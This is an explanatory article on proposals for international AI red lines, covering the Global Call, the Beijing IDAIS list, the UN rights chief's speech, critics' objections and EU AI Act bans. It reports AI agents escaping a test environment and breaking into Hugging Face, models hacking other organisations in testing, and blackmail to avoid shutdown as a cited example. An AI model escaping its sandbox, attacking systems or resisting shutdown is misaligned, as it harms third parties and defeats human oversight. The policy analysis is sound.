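# Can International Red Lines for AI Work? The Paris Summit, Earlier AI Agreements and the Problem of Verification

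## What an AI red line is and who is asking for one

An AI red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that governments intend to uphold in all circumstances. One example would be a ban on letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. On 22 September 2025, as national leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, the organisers of a campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on a set of these bans by the end of 2026.

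As of early December 2026, a few weeks before that deadline, governments have not done so. More leaders now raise concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week, with 135 doing so in 2026, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But on 19 November Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told an audience in Geneva that "we still have no common rules to pace or steer AI development", as quoted in The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*.

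### Use lines, behaviour lines and capability thresholds

A use line restricts what people and organisations may do with AI. Under a ban on mass surveillance, for example, a police force might own software able to follow everyone in a city but could not use it for that. The European Union has already written several use lines into law. According to *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (Katanich, 2026), the bans in the EU's AI Act include scoring people by their behaviour, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, and using emotion recognition at work and in schools.

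A behaviour line restricts what an AI system itself may do, for example copy itself to another computer without a human's permission. A program cannot be fined, so the duty falls on the developer, who must build the system to stay within the line even when a user instructs it to cross. The distinction between use lines and behaviour lines comes from *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post by supporters of the Global Call on the OECD's AI policy website. Some subjects need both kinds, such as impersonation, where a use line forbids a fraudster to make a system mimic somebody's voice and a behaviour line forbids the system ever to claim to be human. The post argues that developers should prove compliance with a behaviour line before release, as the operator of a nuclear plant must before starting the reactor, because a fine after the event cannot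 reverse a loss of control.

A capability threshold is a measured level of dangerous ability at which a duty begins, such as a halt or extra safeguards. OpenAI sets one for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal safety rules. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, quotes the rule that OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model above the "critical" level until it has specified safeguards that meet a critical standard. Work may continue once the company has those safeguards, whereas a red line allows no such exception. Governments can also set a threshold in compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute is only an indirect measure of ability, but a regulator can learn the figure before anyone has tested the model.

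### Declarations, treaties and verification

A political declaration creates no legal duties for the governments that endorse it. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, for example, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement committing them to identify risk thresholds for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A binding treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it, meaning that they confirm it through their own constitutional procedures after signing. The Council of Europe, the continent's human-rights organisation, opened a treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024, and the Global Call's organisers count it as the first binding international treaty on the subject.

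The Global Call does not specify what form the agreement should take. Its signatories want "an international agreement", while the supporters' post on the OECD site describes the demand as an international *political* agreement, which is weaker.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The usual example is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of every stockpile that states declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Hidden stockpiles are a different and harder problem. For AI, the campaign's organisers propose a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would write standard auditing procedures and check systems from any company or country. No international body has that mandate today. Under the proposal, the network of AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced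 models, would also take part.

### The Beijing list of March 2024

The Global Call was not the first attempt at a list. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and the meeting in Beijing in March 2024 produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The scientists proposed five lines and called the list non-exhaustive:

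- Replication or improvement: a system should have no ability to make copies of itself, or to make itself better, unless humans expressly approve the step and help to carry it out. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: no system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
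- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it would or could cross the other four lines.

All five are behaviour lines. None covers mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, where governments as well as laboratories would have to give something up. The deception line protects the checks on the other four, because a clean test result proves very little if a system can fool its examiners.

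Three of the five red lines concern what a system is *able* to do. Under a strict reading, a model that could copy itself would cross the line even if it never had, so a regulator would have to test for the ability rather than wait for the model to copy itself.

The scientists also sketched how governments might enforce the list. Each country would register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, so that its government knew what was being built there. Its domestic rules would have to meet a common global standard, checked by an international audit, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets for their AI. Developers would carry the burden of proof, which they could meet with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The scientists also asked AI developers and government funders to put at least a third of their AI research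 budgets into safety.

### The Global Call

Two non-profits manage the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), directed by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, and The Future Society, where Niki Iliadis directs work on global AI governance. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it in her opening speech at the General Assembly's high-level week, according to CoinGeek. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported that more than 200 prominent people had signed at the launch, including 10 Nobel laureates and scientists working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. By mid-2026 the campaign's site listed more than 300 people, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, and more than 90 organisations.

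The campaign's signatories include the machine learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, also signed. The Chinese signatories include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University. The organisations that signed include Z.ai, a Chinese developer of large models, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, some of whose employees signed as individuals. The campaign did not seek signatures from states, since its appeal is addressed to them.

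The text is four short paragraphs long. It warns of engineered pandemics, mass manipulation, unemployment and a loss of human control, and urges governments to agree on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It says the lines should be clear and verifiable, and should build on existing frameworks and the promises companies have already made.

The deadline is softer than the text suggests. The organisers name two acceptable outcomes for the end of 2026 in the questions and answers on the campaign's site: a General Assembly resolution that welcomes a set of red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by ministers of willing states that launches negotiations for a binding treaty. Either would open negotiations without itself creating an enforceable rule, so judging the campaign by its text in January 2027 will lead to a harsher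 verdict than judging it by this plan. The organisers had also hoped for earlier steps: first red lines endorsed at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, then a clear and verifiable set in the outcome document of a UN meeting in Geneva in July.

The campaign says it "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. It offers ten examples, six on uses of AI and four on AI behaviours. Only three have a counterpart in the Beijing list.

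| Example | What governments would prohibit | The organisers' heading | In the Beijing list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | Handing launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | Use | No |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill a human without meaningful human control and clear accountability | Use | No |
| Mass surveillance | AI for social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | No |
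| Human impersonation | Systems that deceive users into thinking they are dealing with a human | Use | No |
| Children's safety | Generating child sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative contact with minors | Use | No |
| Superhuman persuasion | Using systems more persuasive than human experts to manipulate large populations | Use | No |
| Malicious cyber use | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | Yes |
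| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that facilitate their development | Behaviour | Yes |
| Self-replication | Systems able to replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation | Behaviour | Yes |
| Termination | Developing systems that humans cannot shut down at once after losing control | Behaviour | No |

The sorting is a little rough. All four "behaviour" examples are rules about what developers may build or release, and the cyber and weapons examples also depend on how capable a model is, so they are close to capability thresholds. The Beijing scientists' lines on power seeking and on deceiving examiners have no equivalent among the ten.

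The organisers favour a few prohibitions because they see red lines as the lowest common denominator on which rival states can agree. They also report that participants in six workshops in five countries separately identified the same six domains of risk, from biological and other mass-casualty weapons to the safety of children.

### The UN rights chief's speech

Nearly a year after the launch, Türk (2026), in *HRC63*, took up the demand at the opening of the Human Rights Council's 63rd session in Geneva on 7 September. "At a minimum", he said, the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains must "come together around agreed red lines". He also asked for independent verification. His call was addressed to a much smaller group than the whole UN membership, presumably including the countries that make advanced chips as well as those that are home to the leading laboratories.

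Türk gave no list of red lines. The closest he came was saying that an AI system that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, called this the speech's most concrete line and read it as a point about capability thresholds, though both of Türk's examples are things that a system *does*. Katanich connects the escape example with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. OpenAI later said that the agents had run code on dozens of the platform's servers and gained full access to one. It is hard to say whether this crossed the Beijing scientists' line on cyberattacks. The agents attacked a real company without being instructed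 to, but the line applies only to serious financial losses "or equivalent harm", and the scientists did not define either.

In the same speech, Türk joined the calls for a ban on weapons that kill without human involvement, after reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the month before. Two weeks before the speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral red line" in a joint statement, as reported in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

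A written statement to states and companies followed on 14 September. Türk asked companies to share what they had learned from safety incidents, according to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*. Sada El-Balad's *مفوض الأمم المتحدة لحقوق الإنسان يطالب بإجراءات عاجلة لضبط الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that he also wanted them to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, until safety research is complete. According to the same article, he asked host states to require independent checks of what AI agents can do, reports of serious incidents, and clear legal liability.

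The High Commissioner cannot require a state to do any of this. The US administration had also disengaged from the forum where he was speaking, as Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* pointed out, and most of the companies he had in mind are based in the United States.

### The main dates, and what a line needs

The UN's own meetings appear here as UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* and the press reports of November 2026 date them.

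- 2021: UNESCO's member states adopt a recommendation on the ethics of AI.
- November 2023: the first AI safety summit meets at Bletchley Park in England.
- March 2024: the IDAIS scientists publish their five lines in Beijing.
- May 2024: the Seoul summit produces the ministerial statement and a set of company pledges.
- September 2024: the Council of Europe's AI convention opens for signature.
- November 2024: the US and Chinese presidents agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
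- February 2025: the AI Action Summit meets in Paris.
- September 2025: the Global Call begins.
- February 2026: the AI Impact Summit meets in New Delhi.
- 6–7 July 2026: the UN holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.
- 7 September 2026: Türk asks for agreed red lines.
- Autumn 2026: Norway and Finland gather signatures for a call on the control of frontier models, and France for a Paris Call for AI Security.
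- November 2026: states extend the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons to 2028.
- 23 November 2026: at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asks for a framework for managing AI risk within a year.
- 31 December 2026: the Global Call's deadline.
- May 2027: the Global Dialogue meets again.

For a red line to work, it must first be worded so that an examiner can decide whether a given system or act is forbidden. The states that matter must then accept it, which for frontier models means above all the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Checks must be good enough that a government which keeps the line can be confident its rivals are keeping it too. Finally, a violation must have a consequence. The Global Call's organisers would leave this to national regulators with power to impose severe penalties, while the Beijing scientists preferred to close markets.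 dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported a similar proposal from Emmanuel Macron, who said in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that he wants agreement to the Paris Call's principles to be a condition of market access.

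## The arguments for and against a short list of prohibitions

The case for a short list rests on four claims: that rival states share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders, that they will agree on a few bans more easily than on a full rulebook, that a clear ban lets others notice and condemn a breach, and that it is better to agree before an accident than after one. If either of the first two is false, the governments that matter will not sign. If the third is false, their signatures will change little, and if the fourth is false, they may as well wait. Critics dispute all four claims. Better drafting or inspection would resolve some of their objections, but a few would apply however the agreement was written.

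### A shared interest in avoiding disasters

The campaign's organisers write on its site, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, that governments competing for markets or power still "share a common interest" in preventing a disaster that would spread from one country to the next. In their launch press release, the French Center for AI Safety (2025) and its partners add that fragmented national efforts cannot manage a borderless technology. Heads of government now make the same argument. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, backed the Norwegian and Finnish call of September 2026 "because these risks cross borders", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The signatories of the Paris Call describe the risks of frontier models as "inherently global", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and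 security*.

The events of 2026 support the case for international prohibitions. Agents from OpenAI, an American company, hacked websites that included an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, nevertheless told Reuters in October that the EU's AI Act is sufficient to address the risks from rogue systems, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. She may be right about Europe, but the Act gives Australia no say over what an American laboratory tests.

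A shared interest does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* (2026), an article in the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung, describes how no company or country can stop alone, because whoever falls behind loses customers, capital and staff to competitors, or loses geopolitical primacy. A pause would be possible and fair only if it were compulsory for everyone and could be verified. The same holds for a ban, because each state may prefer universal compliance to none and still do best by breaking the ban while its rivals comply.

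The temptation to cheat is stronger for some red lines than for others. A government that let a machine launch its nuclear weapons would endanger itself along with everyone else, so it has reason to keep that ban whatever its rivals do. A system that nobody can shut down also threatens the country that built it. With hacking tools or mass persuasion, the country that cheats gains the advantage and others suffer most of the harm. The claim that countries share an interest in a ban is therefore more convincing for loss of control than for anything that works as a weapon. For those uses, the objection is about verification, since inspections and penalties can change whether cheating is worthwhile.

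### Washington's objection to global rules

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC), meeting in Shenzhen, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and anything else that would control or stifle the technology. "We won't allow that to happen, frankly," he said. Trump calls AI "SI", short for superintelligence, a word that researchers reserve for systems far more capable than people. News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that he described it as "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and said that the United States was proud to lead the world in it. According to Hürriyet Daily News, he usually argues that international governance could hold the country back in its race with China.

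He had been blunter in September. Asked at a golf tournament in Ireland whether the industry should slow down, he answered "Whoever wins AI wins", according to an opinion article, Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). When AI companies asked the government to regulate them, Vice President JD Vance called the request a Trojan horse. Vance had already warned the Paris summit in February 2025 against excessive regulation. These statements are hard to reconcile with the campaign's site, which lists him among the leaders who have "voiced support for binding international guardrails on AI". He has told AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", but he could give that advice without wanting a treaty.

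Supporters of red lines can reply that a ban which binds China equally leaves the American lead unchanged. The dispute is then about whether China would comply, which is a question of verification. But the word "globalist" suggests that Trump also objects to any international authority over American companies. Even perfect inspection would not answer that objection, because someone would need the authority to inspect those companies. He may be more open to a deal with China alone. On the day of Trump's speech, Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

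Others deny that winning the race would make the United States safe. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argued that if any state openly tried to become the only one with superintelligence, its rivals would turn to sabotage and even attack data centres, according to Common Dreams's summary of their study. Hendrycks later signed the Global Call, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that staff at leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. By early August the statement had 1,376 names. The signatories asked only for the option of slowing down, so it would be a stretch to count them as supporters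 of prohibitions.

*Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, a CIVICUS interview with the data scientist Gabriel Wang, gives the supporters' answer briefly in its headline, which describes the purpose as "preventing catastrophic misuse". This is fair for red lines on how AI is used, since a ban on machine-launched nuclear weapons, for example, takes no product off the market.

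Behaviour lines could restrict developers far more. In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's site, supporters of the campaign say that developers of many current large language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems will stay within such a line. Nobody can yet trace in detail why these models produce a given output. The models also learn by imitating vast amounts of human text, which can teach them unsafe behaviour, so a better analysis would probably show that they do cross the line. Since the supporters also want proof before release, a strict behaviour line would keep many of today's systems off the market until somebody found a better method. The supporters accept this because they think the level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, not on what developers can manage. That position is defensible, but it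 makes the short list much more demanding than its length suggests and gives some basis to Trump's fear of rules that "stifle".

### Safety rules as a bar to access

Some developing countries have raised a different doubt about the shared interest. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 framework for digital cooperation and AI. She said on the podcast *Global Dispatches* that some developing countries had asked the negotiators, "Are you framing safety as a way to prevent access?" They wanted to talk about development, and some suspected a repeat of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons while the other members gave up the right to acquire them.

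The comparison fits some red lines better than others. A ban on social scoring binds every government, while a ban on self-replicating systems mainly affects the few countries with frontier laboratories. Poorer countries could lose out in enforcement. The Beijing scientists wanted to shut countries out of global AI markets if their domestic rules failed an international audit, and a government that can't afford testing staff might fail even if it wants to comply.

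Drafting and funding can deal with most of this. The leaders who signed the September call, including the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, promised to work for access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation in all regions, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Dwan herself sees a growing consensus that governments need to discuss safety, though she calls it "a very new sense".

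### A few bans or a full rulebook

Segerie, the campaign's co-organiser, said at the launch that nations that cannot yet agree on what they want from AI must at least agree on "what AI must never do", as quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). The organisers cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, both agreed during the Cold War, as evidence that hostile states can agree on prohibitions.

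Recent AI agreements are less encouraging. The 22 leaders who endorsed the September call agreed on mandatory tests before deployment, independent evaluators, shared reports of serious incidents, and perhaps a new institution under the UN, but the text doesn't list any forbidden systems. The signatories of the Paris Call also promised procedures, including testing, early warnings and shutdowns. Governments seem to find it easier to endorse a process than to name what they will never allow, which is nearly the opposite of what the campaign assumes.

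Governments that have endorsed a ban have usually done so in loose wording, and the sceptics' main argument is that such agreements last only while their terms stay undefined. The organisers note that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, have backed a call to prohibit mass surveillance, but none of those governments had to say which cameras it would remove. The September call also leaves its terms undefined. It proposes that governments meet when AI systems cross "capability thresholds" but sets no thresholds, and even so the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Supporters have noticed the problem. Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the calls for coordination that world leaders made at the UN that week but asked for "practical solutions".

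The supporters' post on the OECD site replies that drafters can mark one boundary beyond which behaviour is definitely unacceptable and another within which it is definitely acceptable, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them until little doubt remains. This should work where the difficulty is technical, as with self-replication, which consists of steps that an examiner can identify. It works less well where governments disagree about substance. States that consider public surveillance a normal part of policing will resist each new case study, so narrowing the grey area will also reduce the consensus. Better wording can expose such a disagreement but cannot settle it, and a campaign with a deadline may prefer not to expose it.

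A short list can also be read as allowing whatever it omits. The Global Call's signatories warn of mass unemployment, yet none of its ten examples deals with jobs. The concern has some basis in international law. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed", and many lawyers have taken this to mean that a state may do what no rule forbids.

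The supporters answer that red lines are "not a complete solution" and should form a minimum on which countries build. Drafters could meet the legal objection by saying so in one sentence of a treaty. The Hague Convention of 1899, on the laws of war, addressed the same difficulty through the Martens clause, which keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity in cases that the written rules do not cover. The EU's AI Act instead puts its bans at the top of a scale, with lighter duties for less dangerous systems. The political objection is harder to meet, because a government that has signed a list of bans can tell its voters that it has dealt with AI.

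### The groups that want a moratorium

Some campaigners would reverse the presumption altogether and forbid the most advanced systems until their makers have met certain conditions. On 29 September 2026 a group of civil society organisations demanded an immediate global moratorium on the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI. More than 60 organisations and experts signed, going by the headline of Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. "Voluntary commitments are not enough", they wrote, because after each warning the companies go back to accelerating while governments go on discussing future rules. The text, which appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), also asks investors to pause their financing, and governments to begin negotiating a binding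 agreement. The moratorium would last until five conditions were in place:

- Independent assessors examine advanced models against international safety and human-rights standards before release, and certification covers containment and shutdown.
- Companies disclose their spending on development and on safety, together with serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies look for and prevent harm to human rights and the environment throughout the AI supply chain, with civil and criminal liability for firms and their executives.
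- Governments prohibit systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outrun human efforts to contain it.
- Governments keep strict controls on AI in critical sectors, health and finance among them.

The fourth condition is itself a red line, so these groups see a list of prohibitions as one of the requirements for restarting development. The signatories also insist that "the harms are already here", and name mass fraud, surveillance, the loss of entry-level jobs and the concentration of wealth. A list limited to catastrophes would not address many of these harms.

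The two camps overlap. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check 'Unprecedented Dangers'* (2025) records that the director of the Nigerian press-freedom group endorsed the Global Call for himself and the organisation. The group signed the moratorium statement a year later. PauseAI, which wants AI development paused, is also on the campaign's list of signatory organisations. Such groups presumably see the red lines as a first step.

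Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, thinks that the industry's proposal to slow down would fail and that governments must prohibit superintelligence everywhere. By superintelligence he means "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity" (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). He would let other AI work continue, including for defence. On China, he argues that a US ban must come with an international policy to prevent and deter the development of superintelligence anywhere, beginning with bilateral agreements. The idea has some political support. More than 800 people, ranging from the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon to Barack Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, signed a call in October 2025 to halt such development (The Nation (Thailand), *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent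 AI*, 2025). Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026, and US lawmakers have announced one of their own. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, said that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

Miotti's ban takes the form of a list with a single red line. It has the same drafting problem as other red lines, made worse because nobody has yet built what it forbids. A regulator would need a sign that a system was about to become superintelligent, but if superintelligence is defined by whether any human can control the system, the regulator may find out only when it is too late. The moratorium's scope is similarly hard to define, since it covers any advanced or autonomous model with "the potential to cause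 severe or widespread harm". The moratorium would also require the leading countries to give up more than a list would, so governments that now refuse red lines have even less reason to accept it.

Under both proposals, a developer who cannot show that a system is safe does not release it, so no examiner has to decide whether it crossed one of ten lines. If the OECD post is right that developers probably cannot prove safety today, its own behaviour lines would affect those systems much as a moratorium would, and the two camps are closer than their slogans imply.

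### Noticing a breach

An agreed red line gives other governments a definite rule to cite. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, observers disagreed about what sort of event it was. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, holds that recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not existential risk, according to CNA. That argument would matter less if there were a red line against unauthorised intrusion by AI agents, because it would apply whatever the cause.

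Someone still has to find out when a red line is crossed. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic and Meta revealed that their own models had hacked other organisations during testing, but a less candid company might have said nothing. In October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries tried to close this gap with an open letter asking for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which they said should eventually become public. Their proposal would help a red line work and would be useful even without one.

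A clear prohibition can also become outdated. The campaign cites forecasts, collected for a Google DeepMind evaluation in 2024, that AI systems might be able to copy themselves across the internet without help as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. Several of the Beijing scientists' red lines prohibit abilities themselves, not just their use. A treaty on that model could come into force after companies had already released systems that breach it, and governments would then have to recall the systems or ignore the breach. New dangers will also appear, and drafters cannot list behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

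Drafters have some ways round this. They can define a line relative to current defences, as the campaign does when it describes AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. The campaign also wants the parties to appoint an independent body to oversee any treaty, and it suggests that specialists maintain the details. It notes that the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban began listing AI misuse risks in March 2026. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which the campaign cites as a precedent, lets its parties tighten limits on chemicals already on its list without a new treaty. The OECD post suggests a framework convention, in which states agree on general aims first and add specific rules later.

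Each of these devices requires a state to accept in advance rules it has not seen. A list that keeps up better with the technology gives more power to whoever updates it, and a US administration that rejects "globalist regulation" is unlikely to grant that power. Most governments can therefore treat an outdated list as a drafting problem, but Washington objects in principle to the solutions.

### Before or after an accident

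"The goal is not to react after a major incident occurs", Segerie said at the launch. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, a signatory, warned that with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes". Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now instead of waiting "for another warning shot". The international lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the industry's warnings demand urgent legal efforts. The organisers' case for acting in 2026 is that each year of delay leaves less technical and political room for effective action and makes harm across borders more likely.

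The campaign's history suggests that governments act after something has gone wrong. It launched in September 2025 and produced no agreement among states in its first nine months. Then came the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, and by late September, 22 leaders had endorsed a call for control of frontier models that referred to AI systems going rogue. The attack was not the only cause. In the same month, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and the heads of several AI companies had asked for a slower pace. Still, the order of events supports the sceptics' view that an accident leads to agreement more readily than an appeal does.

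The sceptic's case depends on small accidents happening before large ones, early enough to learn from. That has been the pattern so far. A hacked software platform, for example, is a serious matter, but people can repair it. The pattern may continue for cyberattacks, and a government could reasonably add to its list of prohibitions as it gains experience. But an engineered pandemic or a system beyond anyone's control might come without such a warning. The campaign's argument is strongest for these risks, because afterwards there may be nobody to negotiate with, or nothing left worth negotiating.

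The value of an early agreement depends on how likely those events are, and estimates vary widely. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, puts it at more than 10 per cent by the end of the decade. When asked about guardrails in September, Trump said negative people were bringing up things that would never happen. A president who believes that has no reason to make concessions for an early agreement, and redrafting the list will not change his mind.

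## Turning a prohibition into a rule that can be tested

A government that is ready to accept a red line still needs wording that an examiner can apply to a particular system. "AI must not copy itself without permission" is easy to support partly because it leaves so much open, including who is at fault if it happens and whose permission is needed. To turn a slogan like this into a rule, drafters have to settle five things:

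1. The actor. A rule has to name a person or company, usually the developer that trained the model or the business that uses it.
2. The act. Drafters must choose whether to forbid building a system, selling it, using it in a certain way, or letting it do something.
3. The conditions, meaning the circumstances in which the ban applies and any exceptions.
4. The evidence that would show a breach, such as a recording or a test score, and the result that counts as a failure.
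5. The judge, who needs the power to demand that evidence and to act on it.

Wording that skips one of these steps can remain in declarations for a long time. Diplomats have argued for years over "meaningful human control" of weapons, for example, without agreeing on what a commander would have to do.

### A ban already in law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, is the closest thing in binding law to a list of red lines. The banned practices include social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the untargeted scraping of facial images, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The article also bans most live biometric identification by police in public places, as The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes.

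In 2026 the EU added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December. One covers child sexual abuse material. The other covers sexual images of real people, and Jarovsky (2026) reproduces its text in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a newsletter on AI law. This ban prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of a system that generates or manipulates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".

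The ban's opening words cover both companies that sell or supply the system and organisations that use it. The exceptions are narrow. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a briefing by an Irish law firm, a system may alter an existing picture if the change exposes no more of the body and leaves the nature of any sexual activity unchanged. Cartoon-like or physically impossible images fall outside the ban, and an organisation that produces a forbidden image by accident has not broken it.

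General image generators were the hard case for the drafters, because almost any of them could produce such a picture with enough effort. The EU decided that ability alone is not a breach. A supplier breaks the ban if its system's purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the ban if the output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks safeguards that reliably prevent it. The safeguards mentioned in the Act's preamble include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. William Fry's lawyers think a supplier that relied only on its terms of use would struggle to show that they were enough.

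An examiner can test this rule by trying to obtain the forbidden output from the product as customers receive it, repeating the attempt to see whether the result is reproducible, and asking the company for proof of its safeguards. The word "reasonably" still leaves room for argument, and the European Commission has published draft guidelines that are open for public comment until 8 January 2027. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

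The maximum fine for breaking any of the Article 5 bans is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for companies with turnover above €500 million, and for the biggest technology companies it amounts to billions of euros. The image ban is only days old, and it is not yet clear whether the authorities will use these powers. On the ban's first day, the Commission sent questions about "nudification" apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

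### "AI must not pass as human without saying so"

The Global Call's example of this red line on use would prohibit using or deploying systems "that deceive users into believing they are interacting with a human" without disclosing that they are AI. Suppose a furniture shop runs a telephone assistant called Emma, built on another company's model. A customer talks to Emma for ten minutes about a late delivery and hangs up thinking she was a person.

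Either company could carry the duty. The shop chose the name and wrote the script, while the developer decided whether the model would identify itself as a machine if the customer asked. The shop is better placed to disclose this at the start of the call, since the developer may not know that Emma exists. But only the developer can prevent all its customers from switching off an honest answer. A rule should therefore give each company one duty.

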